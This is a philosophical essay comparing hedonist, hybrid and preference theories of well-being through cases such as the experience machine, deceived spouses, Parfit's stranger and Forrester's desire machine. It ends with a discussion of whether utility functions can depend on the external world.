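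Kagan recognized that his argument covers how well off a person is, but not how well that person's life goes. A life includes much more than facts about the person's body and mind, so someone might be well off while his life goes badly. *Me and My Life* (Kagan 1994) argues that philosophers have confused the two and that each may have its own standard. A hedonist can therefore agree with most of what people say about the deceived businessman by holding that he was well off but had a bad life.

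But if Kagan is right, well-being may matter less than it seemed to. Someone choosing between two futures could care more about how well his life would go than about how well off he would be. He could then, in an ordinary sense, refuse a perfect imitation for his own sake, and a hedonist about well-being would have no objection.

### Where the wish for real things comes from

Silverstein (*In Defense of Happiness*) accepts that people want more than experiences, but he denies that this shows what makes them better off. He imagines a world in which tobacco companies have made everyone crave cigarettes for their own sake. Nobody enjoys smoking, and everyone refuses the cure. The smokers get what they want, but it is hard to believe that smoking does them any good. This is a problem for preference theorists, who hold that getting what you want makes you better off. Hybrid theorists can agree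 with Silverstein because they also require enjoyment, and the smokers don't enjoy smoking.

Silverstein's more important argument explains why people want real things. On a theory he takes from the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, we come to want what brings us pleasure, and after enough repetition we want it for its own sake. Mill described this happening with money, which people first want only for what it will buy and later want even when they never spend it. Silverstein expects that he would go on studying philosophy for some time if it stopped making him happy, although repeated unpleasant experience would eventually put him off.

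The wish for contact with reality could have the same history. Deception nearly always ends in suffering, so people learn to hate deception itself. They also learn not to aim only at pleasure, since, as Sidgwick observed, the impulse towards pleasure "if too predominant, defeats its own aim". An experience machine would deceive people without making them suffer, but their aversion to deception would remain. On this account, people who refuse the machine are sincere about what they want, but their refusal is not evidence against hedonism.

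Crisp's draft also offers an evolutionary explanation for why people value achievement. On this account, early hunter-gatherers probably rewarded successful members of the group with food and esteem, and people learned to value success. *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution* (2007) counts this among Crisp's key arguments for hedonism. According to Bramble, de Lazari-Radek and Singer also suggest that evolution or conditioning may explain people's reactions to the experience machine.

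Evolution presumably explains why people value pleasure as well. Crisp replies that the value of pleasure seems to depend less on other people's opinions, since all human beings have sought pleasure and avoided pain, while some cultures seem to have managed without the individualism he finds in Nozick's values. This reply works better against personal achievement than against friendship, since valuing friendship is hardly limited to a few cultures. In *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure* (2016), Crisp himself resists an evolutionary argument, claiming against de Lazari-Radek and Singer that such arguments threaten the principle of egoism no more than the principle of impartial benevolence.

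Silverstein also draws the stronger conclusion that happiness is the only thing good for us, because otherwise it would be a mysterious coincidence that all our desires lead back to it. But his own psychological theory already explains why they do. If pleasure is what strengthens desires, they will lead back to pleasure whatever is good for us. A child may take up arithmetic because her teacher praises right answers, and her interest in right answers then leads back to praise, but the praise doesn't make the answers right.

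The more modest conclusion is harder to dismiss. If conditioning would make people refuse the machine whether or not reality was good for them, the number who refuse isn't enough to show that reality is good for them. The account also gives hedonists a better reply to Nagel, who thinks discovering a betrayal hurts because betrayal is bad. They can say that even a dying man with nothing further to fear might be hurt because a lifetime of experience had taught him to hate betrayal. Silverstein ends with the philosopher D. W. Haslett's challenge to explain why something that could never affect our experiences would make us worse off. A hybrid theorist may be able to answer only that being loved is good, but a hedonist can say little more about why pleasure is good.

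### Real love as advice

A hedonist can sincerely tell a friend to look for real love. Crisp compares this to the way a utilitarian can teach people not to lie. The utilitarian thinks lying is bad only because of its results, but a firm rule against it produces better results than deciding case by case. Likewise, "seek people who really love you" may be the best practical rule for someone whose well-being consists only in enjoyment.

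Suppose that a real love brings enjoyment worth 10. An imitation feels just as good, unless the truth comes out, in which case the enjoyment and the misery together come to −10. If the truth comes out with probability 0.3, the expected value of the imitation is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

so the hedonist recommends the real thing. The same hedonist can recommend wanting love for its own sake. Someone who keeps checking how much pleasure a marriage is producing will probably be a poor spouse and get less pleasure from it. There is nothing incoherent in this. A tennis player can try wholeheartedly to win while believing that the only point of playing is the exercise.

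The hedonist's advice changes if the person can never find out the truth. An undetectable imitation is worth 10, as much as the real love, and if it is slightly more enjoyable, the hedonist has to recommend it. Silverstein, borrowing from the philosopher R. M. Hare, replies that people's desire to stay in touch with reality is good, even though the machine would be better for them. On this view there is no paradox, because the machine is imaginary and nobody has to decide whether to use it. That reply is comforting only while there are no good substitutes, and Greg Stock expected his pill to become available.

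### Lives that feel the same

Crisp asks his readers to compare whole lives, which avoids worries about whether an experience machine will break down. P writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, is brave and loving, and enjoys all of it. Q spends her whole life in an experience machine that replays P's experiences to her. Hedonists have to say that P and Q are equally well off, and Crisp concedes that most of us will recoil from this. But Q never feels a lack of anything, because at every moment her life seems to her exactly as P's seems to P, so it is natural to ask how her life is worse for her.

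Q doesn't complain because she doesn't know, and she might complain bitterly if she found out. Hedonists can't treat the lack of a complaint as proof that someone has lost nothing, because they think people who have never heard music have missed a great deal, even though those people don't complain about it. A hedonist can answer that music would have made those people's lives feel different, whereas writing a real novel would not have changed how Q's life felt. That is true, but it only restates the experience requirement, so Q's contentment isn't a separate reason to accept that requirement.

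Crisp tries to narrow the gap between the two lives by questioning what P has that Q lacks. If the past determines all our choices, for instance, he doesn't see why P is more autonomous than Q. But even then, Q would still have written no novel and have no friends. Crisp also introduces R, who has P's achievements and virtues but takes no pleasure in anything, and he doubts that R's life has any value for her. Many hybrid theorists would agree with him. R's life is evidence that enjoyment is necessary for well-being, but the dispute about Q is whether enjoyment is enough.

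Bramble instead doubts that Nozick's machine could supply the same pleasures, because he thinks "the pleasures of love require love". People who don't love you will misread your moods, or be too impatient or too patient with you, and it may take you years to realise that something is wrong. In the film *The Truman Show*, skilled actors surround a man from birth, and he is miserable until he meets a woman who really cares about him. Bramble thinks the deceived businessman would almost certainly have missed some of the pleasures of love too, even if he never suspected anything. This would also explain why many people say they would enter a shared machine with their friends but not a solitary one.

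Bramble is probably right about most families, so the case of the deceived businessman is weaker evidence than it first appears. Readers may not believe that the man's life felt as good as a life without the deception. But Bramble's claim is about what imitators can do, and a better imitator could make it false. He accepts that if a machine could give someone all the pleasures of love, plugging in would be best for that person.

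Bramble imagines a Same-Experiences Machine to show that this isn't absurd. It calculates everything that would have happened to you outside and gives you exactly those experiences. He thinks plugging in would make no difference to how well off you were, though he doesn't expect everyone to agree. The case removes any doubt about whether the pleasures match, but people who think Q has missed something will think the same about the user of this machine.

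*Value is Fragile* describes a bleak future in which a mind feels constant novelty while repeating itself. Bramble can also explain what is wrong with this future. He holds that a pleasure that feels no different from an earlier one adds nothing in itself to the value of a whole life. A hedonist can then call that future nearly worthless without appealing to the fact that its lovers and friends are unreal. The drawback is that, on this view, a morning coffee that tastes just as it did yesterday is good only for its effects, such as helping someone through the day.

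### Counting false pleasures for less

Fred Feldman offers a compromise in *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004). He thinks of pleasure mainly as an attitude towards a state of affairs, as when a woman is pleased that her husband loves her. Truth-adjusted hedonism reduces the value of such a pleasure when it is about something false, for example if her husband does not love her.

Suppose that Ann and Beth feel exactly the same pleasures. Everything Ann believes about her marriage is true, but Beth's husband has never loved her and is having an affair. Suppose also that a false pleasure counts for a fifth of its strength, a fraction invented for this example.

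| What each is pleased about | Strength | Value for Ann | Value for Beth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her husband loves her | 6 | 6 | 1.2 |
| He is faithful | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Her garden is in flower | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **10** | **2.8** |

An ordinary hedonist gives both women 10. If Beth's husband loved her but was unfaithful, her total would be 6 + 0.6 + 1 = 7.6, which fits the view that such a marriage is damaged but not worthless. Under the theory, the pleasure of a hot bath also counts in full, because the bather is pleased to be feeling warm and really is feeling warm. For the same reason, a person who enjoys a simulation as a simulation loses nothing.

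How to value an ordinary evening is less clear. If Beth is pleased that her husband made her laugh at dinner, her pleasure has full value, because he did make her laugh. If she is pleased that he loves making her laugh, it has a fifth of that value. She may not know which of these she was pleased about, and there may be no precise answer.

Feldman considers this theory a form of hedonism because only pleasures and displeasures have value in themselves. A faithful husband would add no value if he never pleased anybody. In the formula *a*E + *b*R + *c*ER, *a* is 0.2, *b* is zero and *c* is 0.8. But the theory conflicts with Crisp's rule that only its pleasantness makes a pleasure good. It also doesn't fit Bramble's definition of hedonism, which requires any two people who felt the same pleasures and pains to be equally well off.

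The philosopher Wendy Donner proposes a way to avoid this result. Silverstein reports that she counts "authentic" pleasures as different experiences from hallucinatory ones, even when they feel identical, because the cause of an experience is part of what makes it the experience it is. On her view, Ann and Beth haven't had the same pleasures. Silverstein objects that this makes outside facts part of experience by definition, and that one could restate hedonism in terms of how things feel.

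He seems right that the label matters little. What Rawlette's scientist finds by looking inward is the same in both women, and Beth's experiences are the same as they would be if her husband loved her. Someone who accepts hedonism for either of these reasons therefore has no grounds for the discount. Applying it means agreeing with the hybrid theorist that Beth is worse off than Ann because of something Beth will never feel.

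## The view that value lies in getting what one wants

A preference theorist can easily explain why Beth is worse off than Ann. Both women want their husbands to love them, but only Ann's husband does, so Beth lacks something she wants. The theorist doesn't have to discount false pleasures or claim that love is good for everyone.

Beth wants her husband to love her, and none of her own beliefs or feelings can make that true. She feels satisfied, but her desire isn't satisfied, because he doesn't love her. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, notes that on the simplest preference theory, a satisfied desire makes someone better off even without any feeling of satisfaction. Suppose another woman, Clare, has a husband who loves her but hides it so well that she is sure he doesn't. Her desire is satisfied even though she is miserable.

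Preference theorists usually count only terminal desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood describes a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there. If she cancels the trip, the snow does her no good. Similarly, if Beth wanted her husband's love only for the way it made her feel, his deception would not harm her. But if she wants his love for its own sake, it doesn't matter how she came to want it. Silverstein may be right that people learn to value reality because deception usually hurts, but Beth would still lack what she wants.

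Much of the theory's appeal comes from an idea that Heathwood quotes from the philosopher Peter Railton, that whatever is good for a person must be something she would find attractive to some degree, at least if she were rational and aware. It is hard to believe that we benefit people by giving them things that will never interest them. The theory also seems to give the right answer about Nozick's machine, because a user who wants to write a novel doesn't write one in its tank.

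### Wishes about a stranger

Parfit raised the best-known difficulty for this view. He imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers, but Parfit never hears about it. If every satisfied desire makes a person better off, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible. Philosophers now usually set the meeting on a train, though Heathwood points out that Parfit's original has no train.

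Kagan imagines someone who loves prime numbers and hopes that the number of atoms in the universe is prime, and it is. It seems absurd that this fact should improve his life. The philosopher James Griffin, in a passage that Heathwood quotes, accepts that you may be worse off if someone cheats you out of an inheritance you never expected. But he objects more generally that people have desires about so much of the world that most of what they want has nothing to do with their well-being.

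A preference theorist can't solve this by ignoring every fact that the person never learns. Beth never learns that her husband doesn't love her, and the theory was attractive because it implied that this fact makes her life worse. A good revision of the theory has to exclude the stranger's recovery without excluding whether Beth's husband loves her.

### Desires about one's own life

Parfit suggested counting only desires about one's own life, though he admitted that it may be unclear what this excludes. The restriction seems to give the right result in both cases, since whether Beth's husband loves her is clearly a fact about her life, while a stranger's health isn't a fact about Parfit's.

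Mark Overvold proposed a more precise test, which Heathwood reports. A desire counts only if what the person wants can't be the case at a time when she doesn't exist. The stranger could recover whether or not Parfit existed, so Parfit's desire fails the test. But a man can go on loving his wife after she dies, so read literally, the test excludes Beth's desire too. Overvold could reply that Beth really wants to live with a husband who loves her, which requires her to be alive. But then Parfit might want to live in a world where the stranger has recovered, which requires him to be alive too. Whether a desire passes the test seems to depend on how one words it.

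Heathwood objects that the restriction excludes too much. Some people want their team to win as intensely as they want anything for themselves, and a victory seems to benefit them. Devoted parents seem to benefit when their children do well.

Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, argues that the restriction also counts too many satisfied desires as benefits. In one example, an author living under a repressive regime works for years on a book and wants above all for people in his field to read it. A friend smuggles the manuscript abroad, where it is a success, but the author never finds out. His desire is about his own life, so it passes the restriction. Forrester thinks that anyone who denies that Parfit benefits from the stranger's recovery should also deny that the author benefits, because neither man knows that he has what he wants.

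Some people will see a difference between the cases, because the author gave years to his book, while Parfit felt sympathy for a stranger he met once. Griffin suggested counting only desires that are among a person's central aims, which would explain why the author's success matters more. His proposal would also count Beth's desire for her husband's love, if her marriage is central to her life. But a fan whose team wins hasn't achieved an aim of her own, so the proposal also has trouble accounting for her case.

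### Having to know

Forrester concludes that a satisfied desire benefits someone only while she is aware that it is satisfied. She has to want something, it has to be the case, and she has to be aware of both, all at the same time. If you hear about a friend's promotion only after a quarrel has made you stop wanting her to succeed, you never benefit from it. Forrester uses "awareness" to mean a conscious form of knowledge, so nobody can be aware of something false.

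This excludes the stranger and the prime number, but it lets the fan benefit when she sees her team win. It also explains why Clare doesn't benefit from her husband's hidden love. Forrester imagines a man with excellent but misleading evidence that none of his desires are satisfied, when in fact all of them are. The man is miserable every day, but the simple theory implies that he is perfectly well off. Forrester compares him with a man who wrongly believes that all his desires are satisfied, and thinks neither man is well off.

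A rival explanation is that people usually want both the thing itself and to know that they have it. Clare would then have one satisfied desire and one unsatisfied one, and no special requirement would be needed. Forrester replies with the example of a dog that wants its owner home while she is hiding in the bathroom. The dog seems no better off until it finds her, but it has no concept of knowledge and so can't want to know that she is home. He also imagines two copies of Parfit in different universes, each hoping that the number of atoms in his universe is prime. Neither finds out, and only one gets his wish. The rival view implies that the one who gets his wish is better off than the other, the same result that made the simple theory look absurd.

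His argument from rationality is weaker. He says that if people can benefit from satisfied desires without knowing about them, they should happily accept a dollar to forget that all their desires are satisfied. But Ann would refuse even if she thought her husband's love benefited her without her knowing about it, because forgetting it would take away the pleasure she gets from it and much of what she shares with him. Her refusal shows that she values knowing a great deal, but it doesn't show that his love would no longer be good for her if she didn't know about it.

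Heathwood uses the case of a secret affair to object to awareness requirements in general. If his wife had an affair and he never found out, many people would say that it harmed him, but an awareness requirement seems to imply that it didn't. On Forrester's version, though, the affair does make a difference. While Ann's husband is faithful, she knows that he is, and she benefits. On the night he begins an affair, she stops knowing it, since nobody can know what isn't true. She loses the benefit that night, though her experience hasn't changed. So Forrester's theory also conflicts with Bramble's experience requirement, despite its emphasis on awareness.

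The theory is harder to accept when a person's belief is true only by luck. Suppose Ann's husband loves her, but she believes it only because of a letter his sister forged in his name. Forrester holds that such a belief isn't enough for Ann to benefit from her husband's love. It seems more natural to say that she has what she wants and is lucky not to have doubted it.

### Believing is enough

Heathwood's own solution drops the truth requirement. On his theory, someone is better off whenever she wants something for its own sake and believes she has it. The benefit equals the strength of the desire. If she believes she doesn't have it, she is worse off by the same amount. The value of her life is the sum of these benefits and harms.

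This theory implies that the stranger's recovery doesn't benefit Parfit, since he has no belief that the stranger recovered. But it also implies that Beth is as well off as Ann. Heathwood accepts that this is a mental-state theory. He thinks deceived lives can be high in well-being, and that people judge them badly because they score poorly on other scales, such as dignity or achievement.

He also argues that his theory is the best form of hedonism. He thinks that being pleased that something is so is just wanting it for its own sake and believing that it is so. Two of his own experiences seem to be counterexamples. He once craved the cereal Froot Loops, but hated it when he got some. He explains that the desire disappeared with the first mouthful. Another time, his wife unexpectedly began to massage his shoulders, and he enjoyed it even though he hadn't been wanting it. He answers that he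 wanted it as soon as it began. If he is right about pleasure, the two theories are the same, because believing that you have what you want is the same thing as being pleased about it.

Suppose each of the three wives wants her husband's love with strength 10. The table includes only this desire. For the awareness version, assume that an unsatisfied desire likewise harms only someone who knows it is unsatisfied.

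| Which desires count | Ann: he loves her and she knows it | Beth: he doesn't love her but she thinks he does | Clare: he loves her but she thinks he doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All of them** | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| **Those about her own life** | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| **Those she knows are satisfied or not** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Those she believes are satisfied or not** | 10 | 10 | −10 |

Clare's 10 in the first two rows looks too high, but she also wants not to feel wretched, and that desire isn't satisfied. Beth's 10 in the last row is harder to explain away. Forrester objects that a theory with this result is no longer a preference theory, because getting what you want doesn't make you better off. He adds that on such a theory people would do better to deceive themselves whenever that was easier than changing the world.

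Heathwood could answer that a theory of well-being isn't a guide to daily life. Someone who wants her husband's love will try to win it, and hardly anyone can acquire a belief just by deciding to. But a friend who cared only about Beth's well-being would have every reason to keep her deceived, just as a hedonist friend would. This is a large concession for anyone who came to preference theory because of cases like Beth's. Heathwood allows those who disagree to add a truth requirement, so that a belief that one has what one wants is worth more when it is true, but he says the theory is then no longer a mental-state theory.

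### Accepting wishes about the outside world

Some people accept the odd result rather than repair the theory. According to Heathwood, the philosopher Mark Lukas holds that Parfit's life goes better when the stranger recovers.

Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, comes close to this view. He asks what a utilitarian should care about, a question about morality and not only about what makes a person's own life go well. He points out that many of his preferences are about the world. For example, he wants there to be less suffering, and wouldn't settle for feeling as though he had reduced it.

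In one of Tomasik's examples, you are at a friend's house and notice a diary marked private while she is in the shower. You are certain that nobody would ever know if you read it. On a preference view that counts desires about the outside world, reading it is wrong simply because she doesn't want you to. Tomasik pictures such preferences as invisible strings that we break when we go against the wishes of someone who isn't there to see. In another example, a dying grandfather tells only you that he wants his fortune to go to his favourite grandson. If you keep quiet, the law will give you part of it, and you would donate your share to important charities. Tomasik wonders whether anything is wrong with keeping quiet beyond the harm that lying usually does and the general good of respecting dying wishes, given that the grandfather is dead and trusted you.

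He finds this difficult. He would think it wrong for other people to ignore his preferences about the world, and he asks whether that is only because they are his. He leans towards counting everyone's, since ethics is fundamentally about others, but he is "not completely sure". On the larger dispute between happiness and preferences, he has strong intuitions on both sides and thinks he may favour idealized preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more and were wiser. In a part of the essay from 2013, which he calls somewhat out of date, he recalls that he at first thought people who refused the experience machine were wrong. By then he had moved towards the preference view, while Peter Singer had moved the other way, to the view that only conscious experiences matter.

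Wishes about the outside world seem more plausible as moral reasons than as parts of well-being. Your friend's wish that her diary go unread is a reason not to read it, even if we haven't decided whether an unread diary makes her life better. But it is hard to decide which preferences count on the moral view too. Tomasik notes that if everyone cares about everyone else, helping one person also satisfies the preferences of all the others, which looks like double counting. People also have countless preferences they never think about, such as not wanting an elephant to hold them upside down by its trunk. It isn't obvious that satisfying one of these does any good.

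If Beth knew everything, she might no longer want this man's love, so her idealized preference could be to leave him. Leaving may well be best for her, but the theory would no longer explain why his not loving her is bad for her now, while she still wants his love.

### Is the good the object or the pair?

Even if preference theorists agree on which desires count, they can disagree about what is good for the person. *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value* (Van Weelden, 2018) distinguishes two views. If Ann wants her husband to love her and he does, the object view holds that his loving her is good for her because she wants it. On the combo view, the good is the combination of her wanting his love and his loving her. Both views can give the same total for how well off she is.

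The pair of wanting something and getting it resembles the wholes in Moore's theory, since neither half has value without the other. Forrester also calls well-being an organic unity, though his whole includes awareness. But the mental part in these theories is a desire, while for Moore it was the appreciation of something beautiful or lovable. The combo view also doesn't require the object to be worth wanting, so wanting to count blades of grass, together with counting them, would have value.

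Van Weelden prefers the object view because it fits better with how people want things. His example is Ronnie, who wants to dance at a party. Ronnie is drawn to the dancing, not to the more complicated fact that he wants to dance and does. This seems even clearer with love. If Ann told her husband that she valued having a satisfied desire for his love, he might reasonably wonder what part he played in that. On the object view, everything good for a person could lie outside her own mind, if she wanted it.

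The combo view also seems to treat each satisfied desire as an extra good, so people could improve their lives by acquiring desires that are easy to satisfy. The object view makes this less tempting, because Ann wants her husband's love, not more satisfied desires. But if both views assign the same totals, acquiring easy desires raises a person's well-being on either view.

### Wanting to plug in

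According to preference theory, Nozick's machine is bad only for people who want something it can't provide. In *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, Lowe and Stenberg (2017) argue that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is also one for preference theory. They use the machine to raise two objections to preference theory, one of them very similar to the familiar objection to hedonism.

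Preference theory most clearly resembles hedonism in the case of a man who wants only certain experiences for their own sake. The machine can give him all of them, so if his good consists in getting what he wants, no life could be better for him than life in the tank. Someone who rejects hedonism because they think life in the tank can't be the best life for anyone should therefore reject preference theory too.

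A preference theorist can reasonably accept this conclusion. Most people imagine a user who cares about her friends and her novel and is wrong about both. The man who wants only experiences isn't wrong about anything he cares about, so it is less clear that he has lost anything. The theorist could also require that desires be informed, in the hope that he would want real friends if he vividly understood what friendship was like, but he might understand it perfectly and still not want it.

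A harder problem is whether people who want real things should try to stop wanting them. Suppose Dora's desires have a total strength of 80. In her ordinary life, desires with a total strength of 60 are satisfied and the other 20 are not, so her life is worth 60 − 20 = 40. The machine would satisfy only her desires for experiences, which have a total strength of 15, so life in the machine would be worth 15 − 65 = −50, and she should stay out. But suppose a treatment could first replace all her desires with equally strong desires for the machine's experiences. Life in the machine would then be worth 80, twice as much as her ordinary life.

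The treated Dora would still lack the real friends she used to want, but this doesn't count against the tank if old desires don't count. There are good reasons to ignore desires that people no longer have. Heathwood imagines wanting rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party all his life, then changing his mind a week before and wanting easy listening. Playing rock and roll wouldn't do him any good.

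Parfit had a related example without a machine. He offers to inject you with an addictive drug, so that you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he will supply as many as you need. If we judge your life by adding up your satisfied desires, this is a large improvement, but Parfit thinks few people would accept. Heathwood, in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and argues that the difference matters to well-being. The addict may seek the drug every morning without finding it at all appealing, and then getting it may do him little good. But this distinction wouldn't help with Dora's case if the treatment made the machine's experiences genuinely attractive to her.

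### The desire machine

Forrester (2024), in *The Desire Machine*, describes a device that involves no illusion. It uses minor neurosurgery to make its user want everything that actually happens. The user then goes out into the real world, where nothing frustrates him, but he also loses any motivation to change things and becomes lethargic.

Forrester argues that entering this machine would be bad for you, but that preference theory implies the opposite. If your well-being consists in having satisfied desires, you can improve it either by changing the world to fit your desires or by changing your desires to fit the world. The desire machine does the second as completely as possible. Adding a truth requirement doesn't help the theory, because the user really gets what he wants. An awareness requirement doesn't help either, because he can learn about the world as well as anyone else.

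Beth's husband could come to love her, or she could use the machine to make herself want him not to. Either would satisfy her desires about her marriage, even if she knew the whole truth about him. If the new desire is as strong as the old one, the theory ranks the two outcomes equally. The theory seemed to account for the importance of real love, but it gives her no reason to prefer love to indifference once she can choose what to want.

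She does have such a reason if we judge the change by her current desires, since she now wants his love. Forrester thinks this rule would make almost every change of desire a mistake. For example, a child who wants to be an astronaut would have to regard growing up and losing interest in space as a disaster. He overlooks the possibility that people already want to be able to change. A child may want to be happy as an adult, whatever she turns out to enjoy, and giving up space can be a good change judged by that desire. But this shows only how Beth might have a reason to refuse the machine, not that she would be worse off after using it.

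Forrester makes the same point against the proposal that desires should change only in ways that cohere with a person's other desires. Even if this rule forbids entering the machine, life inside it still contains more satisfied desires, and so more well-being. He also objects that his desires today are hardly a coherent extension of those he had at five, yet he doesn't think he went wrong by growing up. And someone with no desires is perfectly coherent, but would be better off with some.

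Forrester proposes that desires can fit their objects well or badly, as fear fits what is dangerous. The better a satisfied desire fits, the more it adds to well-being. If Beth's desire for love has a fit of 1, her new desire for indifference has a fit of 0.1, and both have a strength of 10, then satisfying the old desire is worth 10 and satisfying the new one is worth only 1. Which desires are fitting can vary between individuals, since it is fitting for Forrester's dog to want dog food but not for Forrester. He admits that on this theory a person's good no longer depends only on what she wants.

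A preference theorist can also accept the machine and explain why people recoil from it. Its user comes to want every injustice in the world and stops trying to do anything, and either change would put most people off. Smaller adjustments are less disturbing. If Beth learned the truth, slowly stopped wanting her husband's love and came to want a quiet life with her garden, most of her friends would think she was better off. This may be acceptable because she ends up wanting something good. Forrester's revised theory easily allows that explanation, but a pure preference theory does not.

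### Where the hybrid view disagrees

Forrester's revised theory is close to the hybrid view, because it makes the value of a satisfied desire depend partly on what is desired. A pure preference theorist thinks reality matters only for people who want it. Suppose Dan wants a partner who acts as if she loves him, and has never cared whether she really does. If she feels nothing for him, the preference theorist will say he loses nothing, because he has everything he wants. A hybrid theorist can say that he is missing most of what is good about love. But then something could be good for Dan even if he would never be interested in it, however much he knew, which conflicts with Railton's thought. Preference theorists avoid that conflict, but they have to accept that making Beth more like Dan would solve her problem.

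The two views also differ on desires whose satisfaction nobody enjoys. If every desire counts, the author whose book succeeds abroad is better off even though he feels nothing, but on the strict hybrid view he isn't, because he would have to enjoy the success to benefit from it. An awareness requirement removes this disagreement but not all others like it.

Hooker's depressed doctor wanted to cure a disease for its own sake. She knows she has cured it but takes no pleasure in it. Forrester's awareness requirement allows her to benefit from the cure, while the strictest hybrid view does not. Heathwood would say the case is impossible as described. On his account of pleasure, anyone who wants something for its own sake and believes she has it is pleased about it, so the doctor must have stopped wanting the cure. This doesn't seem true of depression. Depressed people often say they still care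 about their work and their children, and are distressed that they take no pleasure in either.

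## Can a utility function reach beyond the agent's own mind?

Hooker's doctor wanted a disease cured, and Beth wanted her husband to love her. Hybrid theorists and preference theorists accept that people can want things like these, which lie outside their own minds. A sceptic may say that nobody can, because people only ever choose between things that will happen in their own minds. If that were right, the agent who cares only about a pebble on the Moon could not exist, and nobody could want a real lover rather than the experience of having one.

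Peter de Blanc (2009), in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, sets out the sceptic's argument before attacking it. People act on their picture of the world, so a driver who wrongly thinks a bridge is still standing will try to cross it. Once we know everything about the driver's mind, knowing about the bridge doesn't help us predict what he will do. In probability terms, the state of his mind "screens off" the state of the world from his decision. The sceptic concludes that a utility function has to take states of mind as its inputs, so a person choosing between outcomes is comparing the experiences he expects to have.

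De Blanc calls a utility function perception-determined if its value depends only on the signals the agent's mind receives from the world. Pleasure minus pain is one example. The number of living humans is not perception-determined, because it can change without the agent noticing.

People who accept the sceptic's argument argue that a woman who says she would die to save others must expect her last moments to bring enough satisfaction to outweigh the rest of her life. De Blanc finds this psychologically unrealistic. He suspects that brains register joy and pain in something like tally marks, which can't represent very large amounts, though he admits he has no good reference for this. A commenter on his post gives the sceptic a better answer. Perhaps the woman says she would die for others because she enjoys thinking of herself as someone who would, and if the moment came, the pain of finding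 out that she wouldn't would seem worse than death.

### The mother and her son

The commenter's answer belongs to an older tradition, psychological egoism, which holds that people ultimately want only their own good. A parent's love is an obvious problem for this view. Suppose a mother pays for her son's medical treatment. The egoist says that she wants the belief that he is well for its own sake, because it comforts her, and wants him to be well only because that is the usual way to get the belief.

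Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman, answered the egoists in sermons published in 1726. He pointed out that the pleasure people take in getting something depends on their already wanting it. They enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone because they have an appetite for food and none for stones. Likewise, news that her son is well comforts the mother only because she already wanted him to be well. If she had wanted only comfort, news about him would not have comforted her.

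Butler seems right about the mother's relief, but the relief doesn't show that she wants her son's health for its own sake. A gambler is relieved when her horse wins, and she may want it to win only for the money. The egoist can say that the mother, likewise, wants her son to recover only so that her own distress will stop. Testing this would require offering her either the comfort or her son's recovery, but not both.

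### Reading off the imagined futures

The sceptic thinks such an offer would be pointless, since no agent could value the recovery apart from the comfort. De Blanc refutes this by describing how an agent works out the expected utility of a plan. The agent lists the futures the plan may lead to, gives each one a number, and weights the numbers by probability. All of this happens in the agent's mind, but the number can depend on anything in the imagined future, and need not depend on how the agent would feel there. De Blanc's examples are how many people there are and how many of them have ice cream cones.

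Suppose a dying woman wants the money she leaves behind to save lives. One hospital would use it to save five patients for certain. Another would have a 0.8 chance of saving ten and a 0.2 chance of saving none. If she gives each future a utility equal to the number of patients saved, the first hospital has an expected utility of 5 and the second has 0.8 × 10 = 8, so she leaves her money to the second. She will be dead in every future she compares, so she can't be comparing her experiences in them.

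De Blanc illustrates the sceptic's mistake with diagrams. A big box stands for the agent's mind, and small boxes inside it stand for the agent's mind as it would be in each imagined future. The sceptic has shown that every input to the calculation comes from somewhere in the big box, but this doesn't imply that every input comes from one of the small boxes.

This refutes the claim that a utility function *must* be perception-determined, but an agent can still have one that is. Another commenter imagines an agent that cares only about how many paperclips it sees, and its preferences are consistent. Some researchers assume perception-determined functions because the assumption helps them prove theorems.

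### What the axioms require

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't favour either a utility function over mental states or one over things outside the mind. The axioms are usually presented as four. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Completeness requires that, of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Continuity requires that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to an equal chance of B when the alternative is C in both cases.

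The axioms place no limits on what A, B and C are. An agent can assign numbers to outcomes in any way, rank gambles by their expected number, and satisfy every axiom. Completeness and transitivity hold because numbers are ordered. If A, B and C are worth 10, 6 and 0, then a 0.6 chance of A with a 0.4 chance of C is worth as much as B, as continuity requires. Independence holds because mixing the same chance of C into two gambles adds the same amount to each one's expected number. This is true whether the numbers measure pleasures or patients saved. An outcome can also be a whole history, so a scientist can give a higher number to histories in which she makes the discovery herself than to those in which Nozick's result machine makes it for her.

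One way of valuing reality, ranking it above any amount of happiness, breaks the continuity axiom. Suppose a woman prefers a happier real marriage to her present one, and her present marriage to a perfect imitation. Continuity requires her to accept some risk of the imitation, even if only one in a billion, for a chance of the happier marriage. If she would accept no risk at all, her preferences are lexicographic, meaning that she ranks outcomes first by whether they are real and considers happiness only to break ties. Commenters on de Blanc's post give lexicographic preferences as the standard example of preferences that are complete and transitive but don't fit an ordinary utility function. Such preferences aren't circular, so it would be harsh to call them incoherent, but they are hard to live by. The woman could instead value a real marriage a million times as much as an evening's pleasure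 and still satisfy every axiom.

A utility function is so easy to construct that having one proves little about an agent's motives. As another commenter notes, one can describe any decision procedure as maximising utility by assigning 1 to doing what the procedure prescribes and 0 to doing anything else. Similarly, an egoist could describe the dying woman as maximising the comfort she feels as she signs her will, and her choice of hospital fits that description as well as it fits de Blanc's.

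### Two pills

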